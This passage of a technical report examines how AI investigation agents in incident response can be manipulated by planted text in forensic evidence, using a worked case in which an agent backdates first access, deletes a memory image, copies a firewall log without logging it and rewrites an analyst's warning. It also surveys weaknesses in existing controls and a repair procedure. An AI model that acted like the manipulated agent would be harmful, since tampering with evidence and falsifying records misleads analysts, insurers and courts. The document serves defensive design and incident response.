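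When the agent proposes 03:00 as the time of first access, the entry appears as a proposal beside its source. The software could reject some false entries before anyone reads them, for example by requiring every logon time to cite a logon record. E1 lists scheduled tasks, so the agent would have to search the SIEM for a logon record, and the one there shows 02:14.

The analyst's warning of 03:50 also stays in the record. The agent can propose a note that supersedes it, but both versions remain visible until an analyst chooses between them. The analyst then signs and commits the result with a private key kept on a hardware token or in a separate signing service. The signature should cover the event's time, text and source, the version of each artifact, and the number of any entry it replaces, because someone could change an uncovered field without invalidating the signature.

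The collection service can also become a confused deputy. If the agent can choose the period for a log export, planted text could lead it to request a version of E3 that omits the 40 GB transfer. Fixed requests are safer, such as "the firewall log for this server over the past 24 hours". The service should also choose where to save each file, since the Tymshare compiler overwrote the billing data because it let its user choose the output file.

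Proposals also need a low integrity level when other agents read them. If a second agent reads a proposed note, the software should tell it that nobody has confirmed the note. The software should also treat the second agent's output as a proposal, even if that agent never opened E1.

### How Valhuntir divides the work

Valhuntir, AppliedIR's investigation platform, already uses much of this design. According to AppliedIR's *Architecture*, the agent reaches its forensic tools through a gateway, and all its findings and timeline events start as drafts. The agent has no tool for approving these drafts. An examiner must approve them with a password, either in a web portal or at the command line.

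When an examiner approves a finding, the platform calculates a tag from the finding's text and a secret key derived from the examiner's password. It stores the tag in a ledger outside the case folder. AppliedIR's *Security Model*, which calls the platform AIIR (apparently an earlier name), explains that the agent cannot forge a ledger entry because it does not have the key. When the platform generates a report, it compares the approved findings with the ledger to detect findings without a ledger entry, ledger entries without a finding, and text changed after approval.

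AppliedIR lists nine layers of protection and describes the ledger as the only cryptographic guarantee among them. The layers differ greatly in how well they would resist a manipulated model.

| Control | What enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts need a person's approval | Code and a password | The person may approve a false draft |
| Ledger of approved findings | Cryptography | It protects only what the tag covers |
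| Findings must cite supporting activity | Code | The lowest accepted grade relies on commands the agent reports itself |
| Limits on Windows tools | An allowlist of 31 catalogue entries | A permitted tool may have flaws |
| Limits on Linux tools | A denylist of about ten programs, with checks on their inputs | Programs that nobody thought to list can run |
| Read-only case files | File permissions | The agent's process can change the permissions back |
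| 41 rules that protect case files | Settings in Claude Code | Other clients do not have them |
| Warnings about planted text | Prompts | The model may ignore them |

The difference between the two tool lists matters most in an unforeseen attack. Windows blocks unknown programs, while Linux runs them unless a check on their inputs stops them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to protected places, but it confines only the commands that Claude Code runs directly, and the forensic tool servers work outside it. A general-purpose program that can overwrite files might therefore reach the case data through a tool server. The ledger would expose any resulting change to the text of an approved finding, but drafts have no ledger entry.

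AppliedIR calls the file permissions "a speed bump, not a wall". The prompt-based warnings are weaker still. Each tool response includes one of 15 rotating reminders about good forensic practice, and one of the example reminders is about text an attacker may have planted. If only one of the 15 covers this, it appears once in every 15 responses.

The documented design could let the kinds of tampering in the example case go undetected. The ledger's tag for a timeline event covers the description, so if the time is in a separate field, changing it from 02:14 to 03:00 would not invalidate the tag. The platform also compares hashes of each item's content, which might catch the change, but AppliedIR does not specify which fields those hashes include.

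The custody log has less protection than the findings. The platform automatically records access to evidence in this log, which is a file in the case folder. AppliedIR's list of case data covered by the 41 rules includes the findings, the timeline, the evidence registry and the audit logs, but not the custody log. The installed rules may be broader than the list. A company that relies on the platform should check them, because an insurer would look in the custody log for unexplained access to E3.

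Outsiders cannot easily verify the ledger, because checking a tag requires the examiner's password, and anyone who has the password can also create new tags. A digital signature would suit an insurer or a court better, because the examiner signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Even if the approval step is secure, an agent may have other ways to change the case files. If Claude Code runs on an analyst's laptop, it may be able to use the analyst's login to run commands directly on the forensic workstation. It could not approve a finding without the password, but no password would stop it from changing the evidence and other files. AppliedIR recommends either a login that requires a person to act every time, such as a hardware key, or a client that has no terminal and can reach the workstation only through logged tools.

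### What the Find Evil! contest tested

SANS ran a public contest, Find Evil!, from April to June 2026 to improve on Protocol SIFT. The call for entries, reposted as Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!*, required teams to distinguish guardrails in the architecture from guardrails in prompts. Teams that relied on prompts had to document what happened when the model did not follow them. The organisers also asked whether teams had tested for spoliation. They considered a purpose-built tool server the soundest approach, because an agent cannot run a destructive command that the server does not offer.

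For Find Evil!, 4,413 people registered, 291 individuals or teams submitted working code, and 123 entries qualified for judging. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports that 90 incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per entry. In the second round, according to the SANS Institute page on the winners, judges tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation through direct tampering, path traversal (file names that lead out of a permitted folder) and command injection (input that a program mistakes for a command). Almost every entry blocked these attempts.

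Only one of the two results that seem to measure resistance to tampering directly actually does. Protocol SIFT++, which placed fifth, refused all 14 destructive attempts, and the evidence hash did not change. This is good evidence about those attempts, but it provides little evidence about methods that nobody tried. If the refusals come from code, they should be repeatable.

The other figure is the 98.6% recall that FindEvil, which placed fourth, achieved over 552 attacks. Recall is the share of things present that a system finds, so the agent most likely detected about 544 attacks and missed eight. The figure does not show that the agent resisted attempts to corrupt its evidence. SANS lists a separate set of 102 security tests for the code that keeps FindEvil's access read-only. During development, the team found two flaws in its own guardrails, fixed them and published the fixes.

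SANS calls the spread of read-only access "a solved-problem milestone for the field", which is nearly right for original evidence. Teams now know how to keep a model from changing a disk image, and nearly all of the 123 entries did so under attack. The first-place entry shows how the method works and where its limits are.

Evans's *mulder* (2026), the documentation for that entry, describes an agent that has no shell or built-in Claude Code tools and can act only through more than 140 operations, each with inputs of a fixed type. In the container version, which packages the agent with all its software, the evidence folder is mounted read-only. But the recommended command runs the container in privileged mode, which removes much of a container's usual isolation. The agent cannot exploit this by asking for a shell, but a flaw in one of the many programs that parse hostile files might still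 let such a file run code in the container. The read-only mount would then protect the evidence much less.

Mulder also accepts a briefing from the analyst, supplied as a file with a particular name in the evidence directory, and adds it to every phase of the investigation. This puts trusted instructions in the same place as untrusted data, which Biba's levels are meant to prevent. If a team copied loose files from the compromised server into that directory, Mulder might mistake an intruder's file with the right name for the briefing. Keeping the briefing in a separate folder would remove the risk.

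SANS goes further than read-only access and describes fabrication as "effectively ruled out". Mulder's results do not support that. Its server rejects any finding that cites a tool call missing from the audit log, so the agent cannot invent a source. It can still misread a real one. Evans tested three models on a practice case from NIST with 20 known facts, running each three times:

| Model | Exact fact stated | Related evidence found | False positives |
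|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The figures are medians, and a false positive is a claim that the answer key contradicts. Even the best model therefore made false claims in a typical case, although every citation pointed to a real tool call.

A stricter check compares the claim with the cited output. In *witness*, vinayvobbili describes an agent whose findings count only if a fixed program confirms that the tool output contains the claimed details. The developer prefers this to a second language model, which can be persuaded to drop a correct objection. The check would catch an invented address or an altered digit, but it would accept a note that the scheduled task's description mentions a backup test, because the description does mention one.

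A restricted set of tools can also include some that haven't been fully tested. The documentation for VERDICT, another agent for the SIFT Workstation, lists 31 permitted operations in one of its servers. According to timothyvang, 11 operations, including several log readers, had worked on test files but had not yet run on real evidence in a published investigation.

The judges tested how some agents handled false claims. TRUDI, which placed second, received an incident briefing with planted indicators. It ran its tools, found nothing to support the indicators and rejected the briefing. This is encouraging, but a briefing that contradicts the evidence is easier to reject than a false but plausible explanation of real evidence. SANS's account of the second round covers changes to the systems under investigation but gives no comparable results for attempts to corrupt an agent's notes, timeline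 or custody log.

### False findings that follow the rules

Nakajima's work on Velociraptor shows the same difference between restricting an agent's actions and restricting its claims. Velociraptor's investigator role can collect what an investigation normally needs but cannot use the functions that run arbitrary commands or operate on the server itself. The role therefore stopped the command attacks that Nakajima demonstrated, but the agent could still hide findings or report misleading ones because it needed only permission to read the task list and answer the analyst.

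Nakajima therefore also recommends that a person use a checklist to review whether the agent's responses have the required format, contain suspicious commands and stay within the expected scope. These checks help spot attempts to run commands, but a false report that the scheduled task is harmless would pass all three.

Kenneth Hartman, a Find Evil! judge, praised a design that kept its signing key out of the agent's reach, so that the agent "physically cannot forge a verdict". Such an agent can still propose a false verdict and wait for someone to sign it. AppliedIR calls human approval the primary defence in Valhuntir and says that the other measures cannot stop a well-made injection from influencing the analysis.

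A false note does more harm once someone has approved it. While it is marked as a proposal, readers can see that nobody has checked it. After approval, it carries a person's signature, and other agents may treat it as reliable. The signature proves who approved the note, which helps the team trace the mistake but does not prevent it.

Approvers also get tired. If the agent makes 60 proposals overnight and an analyst needs two minutes to compare each with its source, the review takes two hours, and the morning shift may have four other cases. After 50 correct proposals in a row, most people will read the next one less carefully. Software can add to the problem by making approval easy. In Valhuntir's portal, an examiner can approve an item with one key, then commit the approved items with a password. The password shows that a person was there, but not that they opened the evidence.

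The company can reduce the burden by asking for approval only of entries where a mistake would change a decision. In the example case, these would be the time of first access, the verdict on the scheduled task, and any note that the server can go back online. Routine entries can remain proposals indefinitely, as long as reports mark them as unconfirmed. When an entry needs approval, the software should show the original evidence before the agent's explanation, because an analyst who reads a convincing explanation first may look only for details that support it.

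A second person could also reach a verdict from the evidence without seeing the agent's note. SANS's frameworks stress independent validation, according to The Hacker News' *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026). A separate verdict comes closer to that than signing a draft does. It would be too much work for every entry but is reasonable before reconnecting a server that sent 40 GB to an intruder.

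### What the May 2026 guidance asks

Government advice now supports much of this separation. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The text on the Australian agency's website (ASD's ACSC) includes an example much like record tampering. In it, an agent has permission to install software updates across a company. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

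On logs, the agencies recommend that organisations:

- keep agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs,
- hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person approves it,
- record tool use and results in a form people can read, and
- use several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

The first recommendation would rule out the example company's original arrangement, in which the agent writes its own custody entries. An agent could still propose notes, as long as the notes and the logs have separate write paths.

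The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, only the access its task requires, and no ability to change its own privileges. Sensitive actions should require credentials issued for that occasion, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The guidance also suggests dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the component that reads untrusted data does not also act on it. According to SANS, CISA and the NSA followed it in June with guidance on securing MCP.

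None of this creates a legal duty, and the agencies do not discuss investigation agents specifically. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent a memory image that contains passwords is hard to reconcile with that advice. Read-only copies and proposed notes limit what the agent can change, but it still reads sensitive data. A company that follows the guidance closely might let the agent sort alerts and search logs, and leave decisions about evidence and reconnecting the server to its analysts.

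## Checking and repairing a record an agent may have altered

Suppose the company in the example case has not separated its write paths, so the agent still works through a single service account. The morning shift reads the altered note, restarts the file server and reconnects it at 08:10. At 09:20 an analyst looks for the memory image, E2, and finds it listed in the custody log but missing from the artifact folder. The intruder's scheduled task may still be active, so the analyst disconnects the server from the network but leaves it running. The team then has to work out how much of the record is still reliable.

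### Signs that should start a check

A missing memory image is easy to notice once someone needs it. Most other signs of tampering are harder to spot, and all of them can have harmless causes.

| Sign | How to find it | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| An edit without a matching task | Compare the case history with the tasks people gave the agent | The agent corrected its own mistake |
| A deletion | Compare the custody log with the artifact folder | Someone removed a failed or duplicate capture |
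| A gap in custody numbering | Look for missing numbers | The software reserved a number for an entry that it failed to save |
| A note that echoes text in an artifact | Search for runs of words that appear in both | The agent quoted the artifact |
| A hash that no longer matches | Recalculate it and compare it with the first one | A program changed the file when someone opened it |

An unexplained deletion of a collected artifact justifies a full check, because an investigation agent almost never needs to delete evidence. The team can first ask whoever is running the case to explain a single odd edit.

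Custody numbering cannot reveal the unlogged copy of E3, because that copy never received a number. A search for echoed text finds copied wording but misses paraphrases. When the search finds a match, the team should check how the note uses the words. Quoting the scheduled task's description and naming E1 as the source is good practice, but presenting the same words as the team's own finding is suspicious.

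Software should run these comparisons routinely, because people who read a record often miss alterations. The best time to run them is before any step that is hard to reverse. A check at 08:00, while the server was still running, would have found that E2 was missing, and the team could have taken another memory image before the restart.

### The order of the repair

Once the team suspects its own agent, it should:

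1. suspend the agent's write access,
2. preserve its prompts, tool results and logs, along with the record as it stands,
3. find the moment when hostile text first reached the model,
4. mark every later entry by the agent as suspect,
5. compare the record with logs that the agent could not change,
6. rebuild the timeline from the original telemetry, and
7. record corrections as new entries.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, which seems to reverse the first two steps. Revoking write access should still come first, because it destroys nothing and a delay gives the agent more time to change the record. The recommendation matters more for other containment measures, such as resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which the guide lists for AI systems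 with a memory. Either could erase the best evidence of what the model had read, so both should wait until the team has its copies.

The team should revoke the agent's access to the case software and the storage system, because a manipulated model may ignore an instruction to stop. It should also end the agent's open sessions and stop any automated procedures the agent started, since these may run under another account.

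The copies should include the system prompt, the analysts' requests, the model's version and settings, and its raw responses. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model will not generally produce exactly the same output when given the same input twice. It also recommends preserving logs from the external components the system used, such as MCP servers. Nobody should ask the agent to explain itself in the original session before making these copies, because the model may still be under the intruder's influence.

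False entries are worth preserving too, because they can reveal what the intruder wanted to hide. For example, the change in the time of first access from 02:14 to 03:00 is a good reason to look closely at what happened between those times.

### The suspect window

The suspect window runs from when hostile text first reached the model until the agent lost its write access. It starts then, rather than when the intruder wrote the text or when the agent collected the file, because a model cannot act on text it has not received. In the example case, the agent collected E1 soon after 03:30 but did not read it until 03:40.

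| Time | What the agent log shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 03:37 | The agent finds the logon in the SIEM and enters first access as 02:14 | Before the window |
| 03:40 | The harness passes the text of E1 to the model | Window opens |
| 03:41 | The agent adds the scheduled task at 02:21 and the transfer at 03:05 | Suspect |
| 03:44 | It copies E3 to another folder | Suspect |
| 03:46 | It tags E1 "harmless test" | Suspect |
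| 03:47 | It runs a tool that lists the network connections in E2 | Suspect |
| 03:52 | It deletes E2 | Suspect |
| 03:54 | It changes first access to 03:00 | Suspect |
| 03:55 | It rewrites the analyst's warning | Suspect |
| 09:25 | The team revokes its write access | Window closes |

"Suspect" means the team has to check an entry, not that the entry is false. Both timeline entries from 03:41 are correct. Entries from before the window can also contain honest mistakes.

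To find the start of the window, the team has to search the raw tool results, because an analyst's screen may not display everything the model received. The search may also turn up earlier text that could mark the start. For example, the SIEM results at 03:37 could have included usernames from failed logins, where any outsider can enter text. If the team opened the window at the first text an attacker *could* have written, it would have to treat nearly every investigation as suspect from the first minute. A workable compromise is to start at the first text that looks hostile, but also check the few entries behind important decisions, whatever their time. If the agent log is missing or incomplete, the window should start when the agent opened the case.

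The window can extend beyond one agent and one case. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions may carry a planted claim into its next investigation, and other agents may have picked up the claim from the notes. People's entries can also depend on false ones. The morning shift's entry that the server was safe to reconnect was honest, but it was based only on the altered note. The team should mark such entries too, and review the decisions that followed from them.

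### Starting again from the raw artifacts

The repeat analysis has to start from E1, E3 and the original telemetry, without the old notes. Someone who has read that the scheduled task belongs to a backup test will tend to look for signs of a backup test, and a second AI agent may adopt the claim. If the new analysis then agrees with the old one, that proves little because the two were not independent. The notes also reflect the first agent's choice of where to look. If planted text steered that agent away from the minutes around 02:21, a review of its notes would not show what it had missed.

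The analysts should write down their new findings before they open the old ones. They should also export the logs with the shortest retention periods first, since some may expire during the repair.

Raw artifacts need checking too, because the agent could have replaced both the files and their hashes in the custody log. The agent log is more reliable because it contains the hash that the collection tool reported for each file, and the agent's account could not change the log. For E3, the team can also export the same period from the firewall again and compare the entries.

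Restarting from the raw artifacts discards the first agent's conclusions but not the intruder's text, which is still in E1. The same claim could mislead a new agent that reads the whole listing. Using a different model may not help, since the same text can mislead several models. It is safer to have a conventional parser extract each task's name, creation time and program, and let a person read the description field. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used for forensic analysis and suggests running them in isolated environments, though isolation would not prevent a false report.

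### What the company can recover

The contents of the record fall into three classes. The team can derive some facts again from a source the agent never controlled or changed. For others, the original is gone but other evidence supports them, so the team can only corroborate them, and the rest are lost.

| Item | Class | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|
| First access at 02:14 | Derived again from the SIEM's copy of the security log | This is the earliest logon by the intruder that the team has found |
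| Transfer at 03:05 | Derived again from a new firewall export | The server sent 40 GB to this outside address |
| Scheduled task at 02:21 | Derived again from E1, whose hash matches the agent log | The server listed this task, with this creation time, when the agent collected E1 |
| The analyst's warning | Corroborated by the case history and the analyst | The analyst wrote a warning at 03:50, and confirms the recovered wording |
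| The unlogged copy of E3 | Corroborated by the agent log and the storage log | The agent made a copy at 03:44 |
| Network connections in E2 | Corroborated by the tool output in the agent log | A tool reported these connections, but nobody can check them against the image |
| Everything else in E2 | Lost | The agent captured a memory image and deleted it at 03:52 |

The company can state a fact from the first class as a finding, and an outside examiner can repeat the work without trusting the agent. The sources still have limits. The firewall log does not show which files left the network, and E1 came from a server the intruder controlled.

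For a corroborated fact, the company should name the supporting evidence and state that the original no longer exists. For example, during the suspect window the agent ran the tool that lists network connections, but the harness recorded the output directly, so the model could not reword it. However, the model chose which tool to run, and the output contains nothing about injected code or hidden programs.

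Before the team calls E2 lost, it should look for backups and snapshots of the artifact folder and try to recover the deleted file from the disk. Meanwhile, it should stop other programs from writing to that disk, because new files could overwrite the old data. If recovery fails, a second memory image taken at 09:30 shows only the server's state after the restart. It does not include the connections open at 03:30 or any program that existed only in memory before the restart. The server's disk may still contain fragments of older memory that the operating system moved there to free up space, but they cannot replace the full image.

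Losing E2 most weakens claims that something did *not* happen. The company can say that it found no sign in the surviving logs of the intruder running other programs or reaching other machines, but it cannot rule either out. It should therefore search other machines more widely than it would have with the image.

The team then adds its corrections to the record. A new entry supersedes 03:00 and restores 02:14, with the SIEM record as its source. The team should also confirm the correct entries from 03:41, so that later readers know someone checked them. If an analyst writes the missing custody entry for E3 at 10:40, it should give 10:40 as the time of writing and 03:44 as the time of the copy. A backdated entry would be another false entry, even if everything else in it were true. If an insurer or regulator has already received a report based on the altered record, the company should send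 a correction.

The record should also avoid claiming more about the cause than the team can show. A hostile description in E1 and a sudden change in the agent's behaviour after 03:40 are good grounds for suspecting manipulation, but the record should say "suspected tampering" until the team has repeated the analysis with and without that description.

### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on AI agents that exceed their authority. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new preferred term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped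 from test environments and hacked real organisations. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The last column of the table below applies each stage to the example case.

| Stage | Practices | In the example case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Limit the service account and rehearse the repair |
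| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure monitors | Watch for deletions and keep the agent log out of the agent's reach |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Copy the agent log and revoke write access |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity | Test a narrower account before the agent returns |
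| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Correct earlier reports to customers and regulators |

Several of the detailed recommendations from NIST, NSA and CISA would make the repair easier. They advise organisations to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, to agree in advance on indicators and severity scores, and to run drills. A team that had practised would know at 09:20 who could revoke the agent's account and where to find its log. The agencies also advise mapping and restricting the channels through which agents could persist or communicate without authorisation. Shared case notes could be such a channel, but an investigation needs them.

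Johnson adds that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents, and want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Restarting an investigation agent is also a serious decision, because the planted text is still in the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack after a repair, restoring the system in phases, and getting leaders' approval at key stages. In the example case, the agent should process E1 again in a test copy of the case before it regains any access to the real one.

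Parnes (2026) argued on 3 December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, that the practices leave the victims of a rogue agent "dangerously exposed". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies tell those organisations to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. A company harmed by another organisation's agent needs that organisation's logs to find out what happened, but voluntary guidance gives it no right to them. A company that hires an outside provider to run its investigation agent could be in the same position, so it should secure access to the agent log in the contract.

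### When the compromised agent is the investigator

None of this guidance fully covers an investigation agent that has damaged its own case record. The October practices appear to exclude it by definition. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instructed action, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent deleted E2 because of an instruction in E1, the deletion falls outside the definition.

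The boundary is less clear if the text contained only a false claim. The agent might have believed the task was part of a backup test and decided for itself that nobody needed the memory image, so it is hard to say whether the intruder "directed" that deletion. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more broadly, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would include both versions. It also encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt the practices. At 09:20 the team cannot know which version is true, but preserving evidence and limiting the agent's access are sensible in either case.

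An injected investigation agent fits better under ordinary cybersecurity guidance, since an intruder has compromised the integrity of the company's information. NIST (2025) finalised the current revision of SP 800-61, the main US guide, in April 2025. But that revision "does not presume adoption of AI on defender side", according to slides by Nelson (2026), one of its authors, titled *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The slides list several roles AI can play in an incident, including a victim of the attack and a tool for the defenders, and the agent in the example case has both of these roles.

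NIST plans to update the guide. At the same workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed one line of work on attacks against AI, such as prompt injection, and another on misuse and malfunction. Tampering by a manipulated agent would belong to the first. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the update to SP 800-61 as future work, along with monitoring and evidence collection.

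Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) also considers frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for some AI incidents, partly because nobody can observe why a model made a decision. It warns that organisations may then fail to see how far an incident extends and shut down more than they need to. Defining a suspect window helps because the team can limit its checks to that window without knowing why the model acted as it did.

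The Coalition's warning about attacks on AI forensic tools comes closest to the example case, but its forensics section concentrates on investigating an AI system that someone has attacked. It gives no procedure for repairing a case file that a compromised forensic tool has written to. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents of any kind. A security team that uses an investigation agent will therefore probably have to write this part of its plan itself, and should decide in advance who can take over the case when the agent is under suspicion.
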